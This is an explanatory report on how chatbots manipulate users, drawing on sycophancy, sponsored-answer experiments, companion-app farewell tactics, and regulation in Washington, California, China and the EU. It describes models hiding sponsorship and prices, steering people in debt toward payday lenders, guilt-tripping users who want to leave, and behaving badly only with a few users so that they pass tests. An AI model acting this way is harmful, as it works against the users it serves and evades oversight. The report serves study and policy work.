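OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April 2025 update. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, also has rules against manipulating users. Outsiders can judge a company by such rules, but the rules affect a model only through training and testing, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy at the time.

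After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding an evaluation for sycophancy. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, including those of deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. This addresses its mistake in April, when it released the update despite testers' concerns. OpenAI said it would also explain the known limitations of its updates and announce even small ones in advance, which it had not done in April. Like Google DeepMind, OpenAI still judges its own product.

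OpenAI also planned to offer users several personalities and more control over how ChatGPT behaves. This respects their autonomy, but people who mistake flattery for objectivity may choose the flattering version. In the experiments in Science, a reply's verdict on people's behaviour affected how they judged the dispute, and a warm, human-like tone did not significantly change that effect. This suggests that a provider could keep the friendly manner and train the model to give franker advice, which would be less restrictive than making every chatbot blunt.

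Monitoring can catch manipulation that training fails to prevent, but users lose some privacy if human reviewers read the conversations that a classifier flags. Providers could limit that loss by sending reviewers only conversations with many warnings, or by asking the user first, as Adler did with Brooks.

There is less independent evidence about whether these measures work. Later in 2025, OpenAI claimed to have improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them. In December, eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025) reported on tests by psychologists at King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK. Clinicians played people with mental illness, and ChatGPT-5, then the latest free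 version, sometimes gave them dangerous advice. Such role-play can show that a problem persists, but not how often it occurs or whether it has become rarer.

Public benchmarks such as DarkBench, which tests chatbots for dark patterns (habits that steer users against their own interests), let outsiders compare models without a provider's cooperation. But a good score offers only limited reassurance. The simulated therapist in Williams and colleagues' experiment passed standard tests because it behaved badly with only a few users, and a benchmark can miss such behaviour unless its prompts resemble those users.

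Skladany has proposed intervening earlier, by keeping data on human weaknesses out of training. A model that had never learned how loneliness or vanity affects people's judgement would have less to exploit. The main objection is that the same knowledge protects users, because a chatbot has to recognise a delusion to stop encouraging it. Removing the data also might not be enough. A model trained on approval ratings can learn by trial and error which replies win over which users, without any text explaining why they work. Williams and colleagues' experiment does not settle whether a model could learn this without data on human weaknesses, since their model had already been trained on ordinary human writing, which is full of them.

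## Advertising inside chatbot answers

Advertising gives a provider a reason to influence its users on purpose, because advertisers pay for that influence. This differs from GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI did not intend. When a chatbot carries advertising, users rely on the provider to keep paid messages out of its advice.

### How chatbots carry advertisements

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October it had extended them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, but not on the more expensive plans.

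OpenAI places ads below the chatbot's answer. In January, MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* described the plan for a visually separate box, labelled as sponsored, with controls to dismiss the ad or find out why it appeared. OpenAI matches the ad to the conversation, so someone who asks about a damp flat might get advice on ventilation and then an ad for a dehumidifier.

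In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it keeps conversations private from advertisers. Users who dislike ads can pay for a higher plan, or stay on the Free plan and switch ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that in August, less than 200 days after launch, ChatGPT ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. The company now wants to go beyond boxes below the answer. It is exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) reports that in September it began testing business-sponsored agents with selected American advertisers, which would make the conversation itself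 an advertisement if the agents talk to users on their sponsors' behalf.

Other companies started earlier. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a study of personalised advertising in chatbots, reports that Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe were already using people's chat history to choose which ads to show them. Retailers such as Amazon and Walmart run their own shopping assistants, whose recommendations can themselves be promotions. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) reports that Walmart's chief executive told investors in April 2026 that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35 per cent more than those who didn't. People planning a big shop may be more likely to use Sparky, so the figure doesn't show that the assistant caused the extra spending.

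A provider could also put ads inside the answer. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) proposes a way to do this. As an answer about a family holiday in New York moves from attractions to hotels to transport, the system would insert each ad where the subject fits. The paper argues that good placement makes an ad more effective and less disruptive. It also warns that advertisers who bid on individual queries might gain access to sensitive prompts.

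### How models treat a sponsor

A business can instruct a model to favour sponsors in its answers. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton and the University of Washington, tested how models respond to such instructions. In most tests, the model played a flight-booking assistant whose company earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not order it to, so it could put the customer first without disobeying. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial and ran 100 trials for every combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

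The researchers set up seven conflicts between the customer's interests and the company's. They measured two of these, on concealing drawbacks and disclosing sponsorship, in the same conversations, so the table combines them.

| Conflict | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price | 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time |
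| Book the non-sponsored flight the customer asked for, or bring up a sponsored one | GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored flight in 81 to 94% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them |
| Describe both flights fairly | When it mentioned the sponsored flight, Grok 4.1 Fast described it more favourably about 95% of the time |
| Disclose the price and the sponsorship | On average, models that mentioned the sponsored flight left out its price 21% of the time and the sponsorship 65% of the time |
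| Solve a maths problem or promote a sponsored study service | Every model solved the problem, but Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted the service in 47% of replies; GPT-5.1 never did |
| Recommend a sponsored payday lender to someone in financial trouble | Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 0 to 1% of cases, and the other nine models tested in at least 60% |

The researchers found no false statements about the flights. The models steered customers through emphasis and omission, which a customer can't detect by checking whether each sentence is true.

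Models also recommended the more expensive flight more often to customers who showed signs of wealth (64 per cent of the time) than to disadvantaged customers (49 per cent). Some of the paper's figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 conflict, so these averages are safer to rely on than the gaps between rich and poor customers for those two models.

To find out what drove the recommendations, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's wealth and set the commission at 1, 10 or 20 per cent. They measured the customer's loss as the extra price divided by the customer's wealth, so an extra $300 counts ten times as much for someone with $3,000 as for someone with $30,000. They measured the company's gain as the commission rate times the ticket price. Most models responded to the customer's loss, but a higher commission had no consistent effect. Many models already recommended the sponsored flight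 so often that a higher commission could hardly make them recommend it more. Even when the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, models recommended the more expensive one 21 per cent of the time on average.

Instructing a model to consider only the customer usually reduced the steering. But with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, it raised the rate of sponsored recommendations in nearly every case, often to above 90 per cent. A business that wants to protect its customers therefore has to test its own chatbot. Wu and colleagues argue that both the companies that train the models and the websites that deploy chatbots should be accountable for how the chatbots behave.

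The study shows how little protection users could count on if a provider stopped keeping ads separate from its chatbot's answers. It does not show that ChatGPT's current ads bias its answers, because OpenAI says it keeps the two separate. Claude's refusal to promote payday lenders suggests that a developer can train a model to resist harmful instructions from the business deploying it, but most of the other models had also had safety training and did not resist.

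### Two shopping experiments

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured the effect on people. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book they believed they would receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers had secretly picked one in five books at random to be sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, and the rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

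The last column shows how well participants could identify the promoted books. It is the share of each person's guesses that were right, averaged across participants, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
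| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people had chosen at random, about 20 per cent would have picked a sponsored book. Moving from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book. When the chatbot tried to persuade people without labels or concealment, only 22.3 per cent of them noticed any bias.

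The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the margin of error includes both no reduction and a reduction of about 12 points. The comparison is also weaker because the researchers recruited the labelled group two weeks after the unlabelled one. Even with the labels, more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the label but did not consider it when judging the chatbot's arguments. Their analysis of the conversations suggests a further reason, since the tactics most closely associated with choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. A label on the sponsored book does not show that the chatbot has undersold the others. The models also occasionally presented sponsorship as a mark of quality.

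It is less clear whether the steering hurt anyone. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping their books fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups and hardly changed in the search group. So the influence bypassed people's judgement without leaving most of them unhappy with the result. However, a free novel is a weak test of harm, because nobody had to pay for the book and a bad one wastes only a few evenings.

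*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that looked more closely at people who notice the steering. In it, 528 British participants spent ten minutes asking a GPT-4 assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, and then said which they would buy. The researchers had told the assistant to favour one of the two without lying.

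About 36 per cent of participants would have switched books if the assistant had favoured the other one. This figure compares steering in opposite directions, so the effect against a neutral assistant would be smaller. About 61 per cent noticed the steering, and nearly all of those identified its direction. They were still significantly more likely to choose the promoted book. The effect looked weaker among them than among people who did not notice, but that difference could have been chance.

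Participants had also read beforehand that the assistant worked for a seller who preferred to sell certain books. Like the "Sponsored" labels, this disclosure left much of the influence in place. Choosing the promoted book wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the two novels cost about the same and had similar ratings. The choice was also hypothetical, so participants had little to lose by following the assistant's suggestion.

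### When misleading users pays

*A model of behavioral manipulation*, a Brookings Institution working paper, explains when a platform profits from misleading its users. In the model, the platform repeatedly offers a user a product at a price. The user learns how good the product is by using it, but some products are "glossy" and seem better than they are for a while. The platform can tell which products are glossy because it has seen how similar users reacted.

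In a simplified version with illustrative numbers, a chatbot can recommend either of two monthly subscriptions and keeps the whole price. The plain one is worth £10 a month to the user and appears to be worth that much. The glossy one is worth £6 but appears to be worth £14. The chatbot charges what each appears to be worth, and users who discover that the glossy one is worth less than they pay cancel it and never take the chatbot's advice again.

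The plain subscription earns the platform £120 over a year. If users see through the glossy one after two months, it earns only £28, so the platform earns more by recommending the plain one. If they take ten months, the glossy one earns £140, and each user has overpaid by £80. The glossy subscription becomes more profitable once the deception lasts nine months.

Data helps the platform identify the products and users for which the deception will last. The working paper finds that platforms with more products do more harm when gloss lasts. If, for illustration, each product has a 1 per cent chance of staying glossy long enough to be worth pushing on a particular user, a platform with ten products has about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one, while a platform with 500 is almost certain to. But when users learn quickly, better data helps them, because the platform uses it to recommend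 products that suit them.

This suggests that the danger varies with what the chatbot is selling. Someone who buys a dull novel on a chatbot's recommendation soon finds out, but someone who chooses a pension fund that way may need years to discover that it charges too much. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) raises the possibility that a model could bias its answers on a political issue towards a party that has paid, which a voter might never discover.

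Competition between platforms may not reduce manipulation. The working paper leaves open whether several rival platforms would manipulate users less than one large one, and says this may depend on how far consumers recognise that they might be manipulated. Most people in the book experiment did not recognise this.

### Separation, paid plans and bans

There is better evidence for keeping the sponsor out of the model's instructions than for labelling ads. In the book experiment, 26.8 per cent of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot described every book neutrally, 34 percentage points fewer than when it was told to persuade. OpenAI's format may steer people even less, because its ads are labelled and come after the answer, but the experiment did not test this format.

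Users have to take this separation on trust, however. Salvi and colleagues note that a chatbot is hard to audit without access to its objectives, constraints and logs. They suggest regulators could require companies to separate recommendations from commercial goals and have independent auditors inspect the instructions given to the model. An outsider could also ask free and paid ChatGPT accounts the same shopping questions and compare the brands each recommends. A difference would justify further investigation but wouldn't prove bias, because the two plans may use different models.

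Paying for a plan without ads removes one commercial motive and leaves the choice with the user. But it protects only people who can afford it, and a ChatGPT subscription doesn't protect them when they use a retailer's assistant. OpenAI argues that advertising keeps ChatGPT available to people who don't pay. Wu and colleagues reply that if ads make the advice worse, the free product is worth less than the paid one, and arguments about access should take that into account. OpenAI's option of fewer messages without ads is a useful compromise, since users give up some convenience instead of money.

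A ban on all chatbot advertising would remove the conflict of interest, but also the income that supports free use. Narrower bans are easier to defend. Werner and colleagues suggest banning conversational toys that advertise to children. Advertising for payday loans is another candidate, because most models readily recommended these loans to people in financial trouble. Owens and Law would go further and make AI agents owe users a legal duty of loyalty, as human agents do.

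Existing law may already cover some of this advertising. Wu and colleagues point out that the US Federal Trade Commission treats a ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but secretly depends on payment. A chatbot that recommends a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship does something similar. But disclosure would satisfy that rule, and the shopping experiments suggest that most of the influence remains when disclosure is the only safeguard.

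### Detecting and blocking promoted content

Ad blockers work on ordinary websites because the ads are separate from the content. The same approach could remove a labelled ad below a ChatGPT answer, but such ads are the least persuasive kind of chatbot advertising. When the promotion is part of the advice, a tool would have to rewrite the answer to remove it.

Detection is less intrusive, but there is little evidence that it works. The browser tool built by Poonsiriwong and colleagues looks for brand bias (a chatbot unduly favouring a product) and four other dark patterns. It classifies each reply using Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. The classifier agreed with the researchers' script about where manipulation occurred 92 per cent of the time on the 90 replies they used to select it, but only about 80 per cent of the time during the experiment. These figures combine all five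 patterns, so they don't measure how well the tool detects paid promotion. The researchers also did not compare its classifications with human judgements of each reply.

Reading conversations, however carefully, won't reveal all promotion. A chatbot might use the same words to recommend an airline whether the airline suits the customer or pays for the recommendation. Wu and colleagues could expose the bias only by running hundreds of trials and changing the sponsor each time. An independent tester can run such trials if the provider grants access, but a tool on a user's computer can check only that user's conversations.

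Users may protect themselves better by changing the question. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reproduced the conflict-of-interest experiments on twelve models and added a user prompt of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words). The prompt eliminated the preference for sponsored products in every model. Asking for a comparison makes it harder for a chatbot to leave out a price or a competing product. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people followed biased brand recommendations 29 per cent of the time. This was the lowest rate for any of the five dark patterns, possibly because people saw both alternatives named.

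This defence is free and sends no data to another company. But users have to remember it, and people who don't suspect that a chatbot is steering them have no reason to. Software on the user's device could add the request to every shopping question automatically, without having to judge the replies. However, the prompt did not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products. Someone in debt who gets a table of payday lenders is still choosing between bad loans, so the model itself has to refuse to promote them.

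## Companion chatbots and the laws that bind their providers

Apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots that act as friends, romantic partners or confidants. Their providers earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they gain when users stay longer. Several governments now regulate how companion chatbots keep people talking. These laws mostly hold the company that runs the app responsible, whether or not it trained the underlying model.

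### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations across three sets of chat records. In some of those sets, more than half of the longest conversations included one. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave while the app can still respond.

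The researchers tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two people coded 200 replies from each app and found manipulation in 59 per cent of replies on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The study's headline average of 37.4 per cent excludes Flourish. Including it would lower the average to 31 per cent.

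Flourish's result suggests that companies can avoid these replies. The study does not establish why the other apps produce them. A company may have instructed its chatbot to discourage users from leaving, or the model may have learned to do so in training. On Character.ai, users create many of the characters, so the creator of a clingy character may also be partly responsible.

The researchers measured the effect by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

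| Companion's reply to the farewell | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Claims to need the user | 0.93 | 42 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

The hint increased the number of messages more than fifteenfold but kept people for only about 80 seconds longer. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent answered politely. People responded to the hint out of curiosity and to the other replies out of anger, not because they were enjoying themselves.

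These participants were being paid and had just finished a compulsory chat with a stranger. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find a plea to stay much harder to ignore, or might have learned to ignore it. In a follow-up experiment, the hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, but neither is long enough to form a relationship.

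In a final experiment, 1,137 adults read one of the replies and rated the company behind it. Replies in which the chatbot claimed to need the user or described restraining them made people more inclined to abandon the app and warn others. The hint, which had kept people longest, had neither effect. Customers may therefore punish companies for the crudest tactics but not for the most effective one, which strengthens the case for regulation.

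### Washington's list of banned techniques

Washington State has legislated directly against this conduct. Governor Bob Ferguson signed HB 2225 on 24 March 2026, according to *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?* (Loring, 2026). *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) covers chatbots that respond in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. It exempts most customer service bots, game characters and voice assistants, as well as narrow teaching tools. A general chatbot that remembers its users could fall within the definition.

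Operators must tell every user that the chatbot is not human, at the start and at least every three hours. If an operator knows that a user is under 18, or directs the chatbot at minors, the reminders must come every hour. The operator must then also take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", which cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. The law gives eight examples:

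- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic relationship
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
- promoting isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
- encouraging minors to keep information from parents or other trusted adults
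- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship

A companion that begs a teenager not to leave clearly falls under the fourth example. One that hints it has one more thing to say is harder to classify, because it does not pretend to be distressed. A court could treat the hint as discouraging a break, or apply the general definition, since the list is not exhaustive. The law also covers excessive praise "designed" to create attachment, but a company could argue that its model became sycophantic through training on user ratings, without anyone designing it to.

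De Freitas and colleagues tested adults, but HB 2225 gives adults only the reminders and the suicide safeguards and reserves its further protections for minors. The legislature went further for minors because it believed they face a greater risk of emotional dependency. That is plausible, but the farewell study did not test it.

Jon Pincus, who runs a privacy newsletter and testified on an early version of the bill, was among the critics who wanted a stronger one. He argues in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* that the most powerful manipulative technique is the chatbot's use of "I", which the list omits, and that a notice every three hours cannot counter it. Cheng and colleagues' finding that labelling advice as AI-written barely reduced its influence supports his doubts about notices. But a ban on "I" would also affect harmless conversations,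 and the farewell study did not test whether it would reduce manipulation.

### California's disclosures and China's wider ban

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Operators must disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also have a protocol for responding to suicidal users and recommend a break every three hours to users they know are minors. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out that California has no comparable ban on manipulative engagement techniques. An app that reminds teenagers to take breaks could therefore still make them feel guilty for doing so.

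China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, protect adults as well. They apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Providers must not induce emotional dependency, damage users' real relationships or use emotional manipulation to push them into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. This wording covers hints that keep the user talking as well as guilt trips, so nobody has to decide whether the companion was feigning distress.

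Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. Providers must assess the safety of a service before launch and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that a provider has completed the required assessment before they list its app.

*Value Embedding and Procedural Defence* (Xin Yanyan, 2026) compares an earlier draft of the Chinese rules with the laws of California and New York. In Xin's account, the American laws let adults decide what kind of artificial relationship they want and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. China treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values, including political ones, into the service. The article that forbids emotional manipulation also forbids content that violates "socialist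 core values", so a provider's monitoring for manipulation can also be used for censorship.

The Chinese scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) also criticise the final rules for defining terms loosely and leaving it unclear who is responsible. They want separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which would help when one company trains the model and another runs the app. They also want mental state to be a factor in identifying vulnerable users. This could protect a depressed adult whom an age limit misses, but the provider would have to learn about the user's mental health.

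### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union bans manipulation by AI systems in general, with no special rule for companions. Article 5 of the AI Act covers subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. For the ban to apply, the technique must:

- aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
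- lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken
- cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to

A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm.

De Freitas and colleagues think manipulative farewells fit legal definitions of dark patterns, including the EU's, but these farewells meet only part of the test in Article 5. If a companion pleads with a lonely man not to log off and he stays for another minute, the plea may have impaired his judgement and changed his decision, but one lost minute is not significant harm. The case would be much stronger if the same pleas kept him up every night until he lost his job. Somebody would still have to show that the chatbot contributed to the job loss, and not only the loneliness that led him to use it.

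Without the harm requirement, a broad ban on manipulation could cover ordinary advertising and a fitness coach's pep talk. But the requirement may also force authorities to wait for evidence of serious harm before they can act on a practice that does slight harm to millions of people. Washington avoids this problem for minors by listing the prohibited conduct, though companies can try to work around the list.

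The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code for companies that train the most capable models. Signing it is one way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on those models. The code names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Signatories have to test for the risk, decide whether it is acceptable, reduce it where necessary and report to the EU's AI Office. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators in most cases, which goes further than Google DeepMind's promise to involve experts as needed.

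The code covers strategic manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A companion chatbot's attempt to guilt-trip its user would rarely qualify, and the code does not normally bind a small firm that builds a companion on a model licensed from another company.

### The state of enforcement

Most of these laws are too new for anyone to judge how well regulators enforce them.

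| Law | Who can act on a breach | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Washington's HB 2225 | Injured users and the attorney general | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 243 | Injured users | In force since January 2026 |
| China's Interim Measures | Government agencies | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | National authorities | In force since February 2025, with fines available since August 2025 |
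| EU code of practice | The European Commission, through the AI Act's duties on model providers | Voluntary; the Act sets August 2026 as the start of the Commission's power to fine |

The EU's fines are far larger than China's. A breach of Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Latham & Watkins reports that China's fines reach 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious breaches, and up to twice that when a breach endangers life or health and causes harm. A large company could easily absorb the Chinese fines, so the power to suspend its service is the greater threat.

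Loring notes that in September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. He expects that chatbots that mislead users about their limitations or incentives could also face scrutiny under the existing federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

### Who has to prove what

HB 2225 treats every violation as an unfair or deceptive act under Washington's Consumer Protection Act. A plaintiff therefore doesn't have to persuade a court that guilt-tripping a teenager is unfair, but must still show that the operator knew the user was a minor or directed the chatbot at minors, and that it failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it.

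Users' right to sue in Washington is limited because the Consumer Protection Act requires private plaintiffs to show injury to their business or property, and the state's courts do not count emotional distress. A teenager could claim back money spent on virtual gifts for a companion chatbot, but would have a much weaker claim under this law for lost sleep and friendships, though the attorney general could still sue the operator. According to LexBlog, the act also doesn't provide statutory damages, which are fixed sums that a plaintiff can claim without proving the size of the loss. An injured user in California can claim at least $1,000 per violation, but the state doesn't ban chatbots from guilt-tripping users.

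Psychological harm is difficult to prove in any jurisdiction. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* observes that heavy use can look like addiction and that many things affect a person's mental health. The companies suspected of causing harm also often hold the only data that could settle the matter. Rules about conduct avoid much of this difficulty. De Freitas and colleagues collected 200 replies per app without needing any company's permission, and a regulator could repeat the test every month using accounts registered to fictitious 15-year-olds. Under HB 2225, the results could be strong evidence that an operator's measures were inadequate, though they would not prove that any child suffered harm.

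### Free speech

In the United States, a company can object that a ban on certain replies restricts speech because of its content. The Institute for Law & AI notes that federal courts have blocked laws in Hawaii and California against deceptive AI-generated election material, reasoning that such broad laws could deter parody and satire. Washington's list raises similar questions, because a romantic story written with a 17-year-old or a scene from a school play may count as "mimicking romantic partnership".

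Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold at that early stage that Character.AI's output was speech. Defenders of Washington's law can also argue that it regulates a commercial practice, applies its strictest rules only to minors and requires only reasonable measures. That argument is strongest for a chatbot's pleas to stay, because the company gains from the delay and the user has already said they want to leave. It is weaker for romance, which some older teenagers seek out. California's disclosures are legally safer because courts generally tolerate required factual notices more than bans on what a company may say.

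Some objections concern autonomy more than constitutional law. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from a privacy professionals' association, remarks that in many ways such bills "seek to regulate loneliness". An adult may want a companion that says it misses them. China's ban on inducing dependency could take that choice away, while a ban on making it hard to leave a conversation would protect the user's decision to end it without interfering in the relationship.

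### Age checks and monitoring for distress

To protect minors, a provider must know which users are minors. HB 2225 does not require operators to check ages, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 may get only the protections given to adults, and operators have some reason not to find out a user's real age. China requires providers to identify minors, which closes this gap, but adults may then have to prove their age or let the provider estimate it from their behaviour. A leaked record linking users' identities to their chats would be especially damaging if the app hosts sexual or romantic conversations.

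Monitoring for distress intrudes further. Washington requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts in users of any age and refer them to a crisis service. If the alarm is false, the user sees a hotline number they don't need. In China, a provider that detects a threat to life must notify the user's guardian or emergency contact. This could save someone who would never call a hotline, but a false alarm could reveal a private conversation to a relative. Providers must also let parents see summaries of a child's use, which might discourage a teenager from asking about sexuality or abuse at home.

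China limits some of these risks by requiring providers to encrypt chat data, let users delete it, and obtain separate consent before training models on sensitive information. Washington's rule allows a more private design, in which software on the user's phone could detect the warning signs and display the hotline. The operator would then need only a count of referrals, which the law requires it to publish each year.

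### SHIELD, a second model that checks the companion

A provider that must take reasonable measures could have another AI model check its companion's replies. Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, built such a system, called SHIELD. It instructs an ordinary language model to look for manipulative engagement, over-attachment, boundary violations, abusive role-play and encouragement of social isolation. If SHIELD finds any of these problems, it adds a warning to the reply.

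The researchers wrote 100 test prompts with the help of language models and gave them to five general-purpose models. A psychotherapist on the team judged 64 of the 498 usable replies inappropriate. SHIELD caught 38 of these and wrongly flagged 22 of the acceptable replies. A version without detailed instructions, which only named the five problems, caught only about 30 per cent of the inappropriate replies, and Llama Guard 4, a model made for safety filtering, caught none.

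Ben-Zion and colleagues report that SHIELD cut inappropriate content from 12.9 to 5.2 per cent. The lower figure counts every correctly flagged reply as removed, but a user would still see the reply beside a warning. No users took part, so the study does not show whether the warnings would help. Each test was a single prompt and reply, while dependence on a companion develops over weeks. The tested models were not companion apps, only one person judged the replies, and the researchers gave no separate result for manipulative engagement.

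SHIELD might work better if it checked only replies to farewells. If 37.4 per cent of those replies were manipulative, as in the five apps, and SHIELD were as accurate as in the test, it would correctly flag 222 of every 1,000 replies and wrongly flag about 32, so nearly nine in ten warnings would be right. In ordinary conversation, where manipulative replies may be much rarer, most of its warnings could be false alarms. Checking only replies to farewells would also mean processing much less of the conversation.

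Ben-Zion and colleagues acknowledge that companies have little reason to adopt such a system voluntarily, because it slows the chat and can reduce the engagement they profit from. They suggest that regulators could require a supervisory system to halve inappropriate content while leaving 90 per cent of appropriate replies untouched. SHIELD met that standard on average, even though it missed two in five bad replies. It failed on Google's small Gemma 3 model, leaving only 84 per cent of appropriate replies untouched, so a regulator would need to test the system with the model each app uses.

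## Advance training and live warnings, tested with AI Watchdog

Companion chatbot laws and supervisory systems such as SHIELD both rely on the provider to act. Users can also protect themselves by learning beforehand to recognise manipulation or by running software that warns them during a conversation. Most research on advance training concerns news and social media posts. In August 2026, a team based mainly at the MIT Media Lab tested training and live warnings in conversations with a chatbot.

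### How prebunking works

Prebunking teaches people about manipulative tactics before they encounter them. It grew out of inoculation theory, which William McGuire developed in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), the theory holds that exposure to weakened arguments helps people build defences against later persuasion.

Modern prebunking usually targets tactics rather than particular claims. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* describes five short videos, each about one tactic, such as scapegoating or a false choice between two options. Each video warns viewers that someone may try to mislead them, explains what is wrong with the tactic, and shows harmless, funny examples of it. Viewers should be able to recognise the tactic in claims they have never seen before. Other researchers use games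 in which the player produces misinformation.

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 prebunking experiments with 37,025 participants to test whether the training made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, or only more suspicious of all news.

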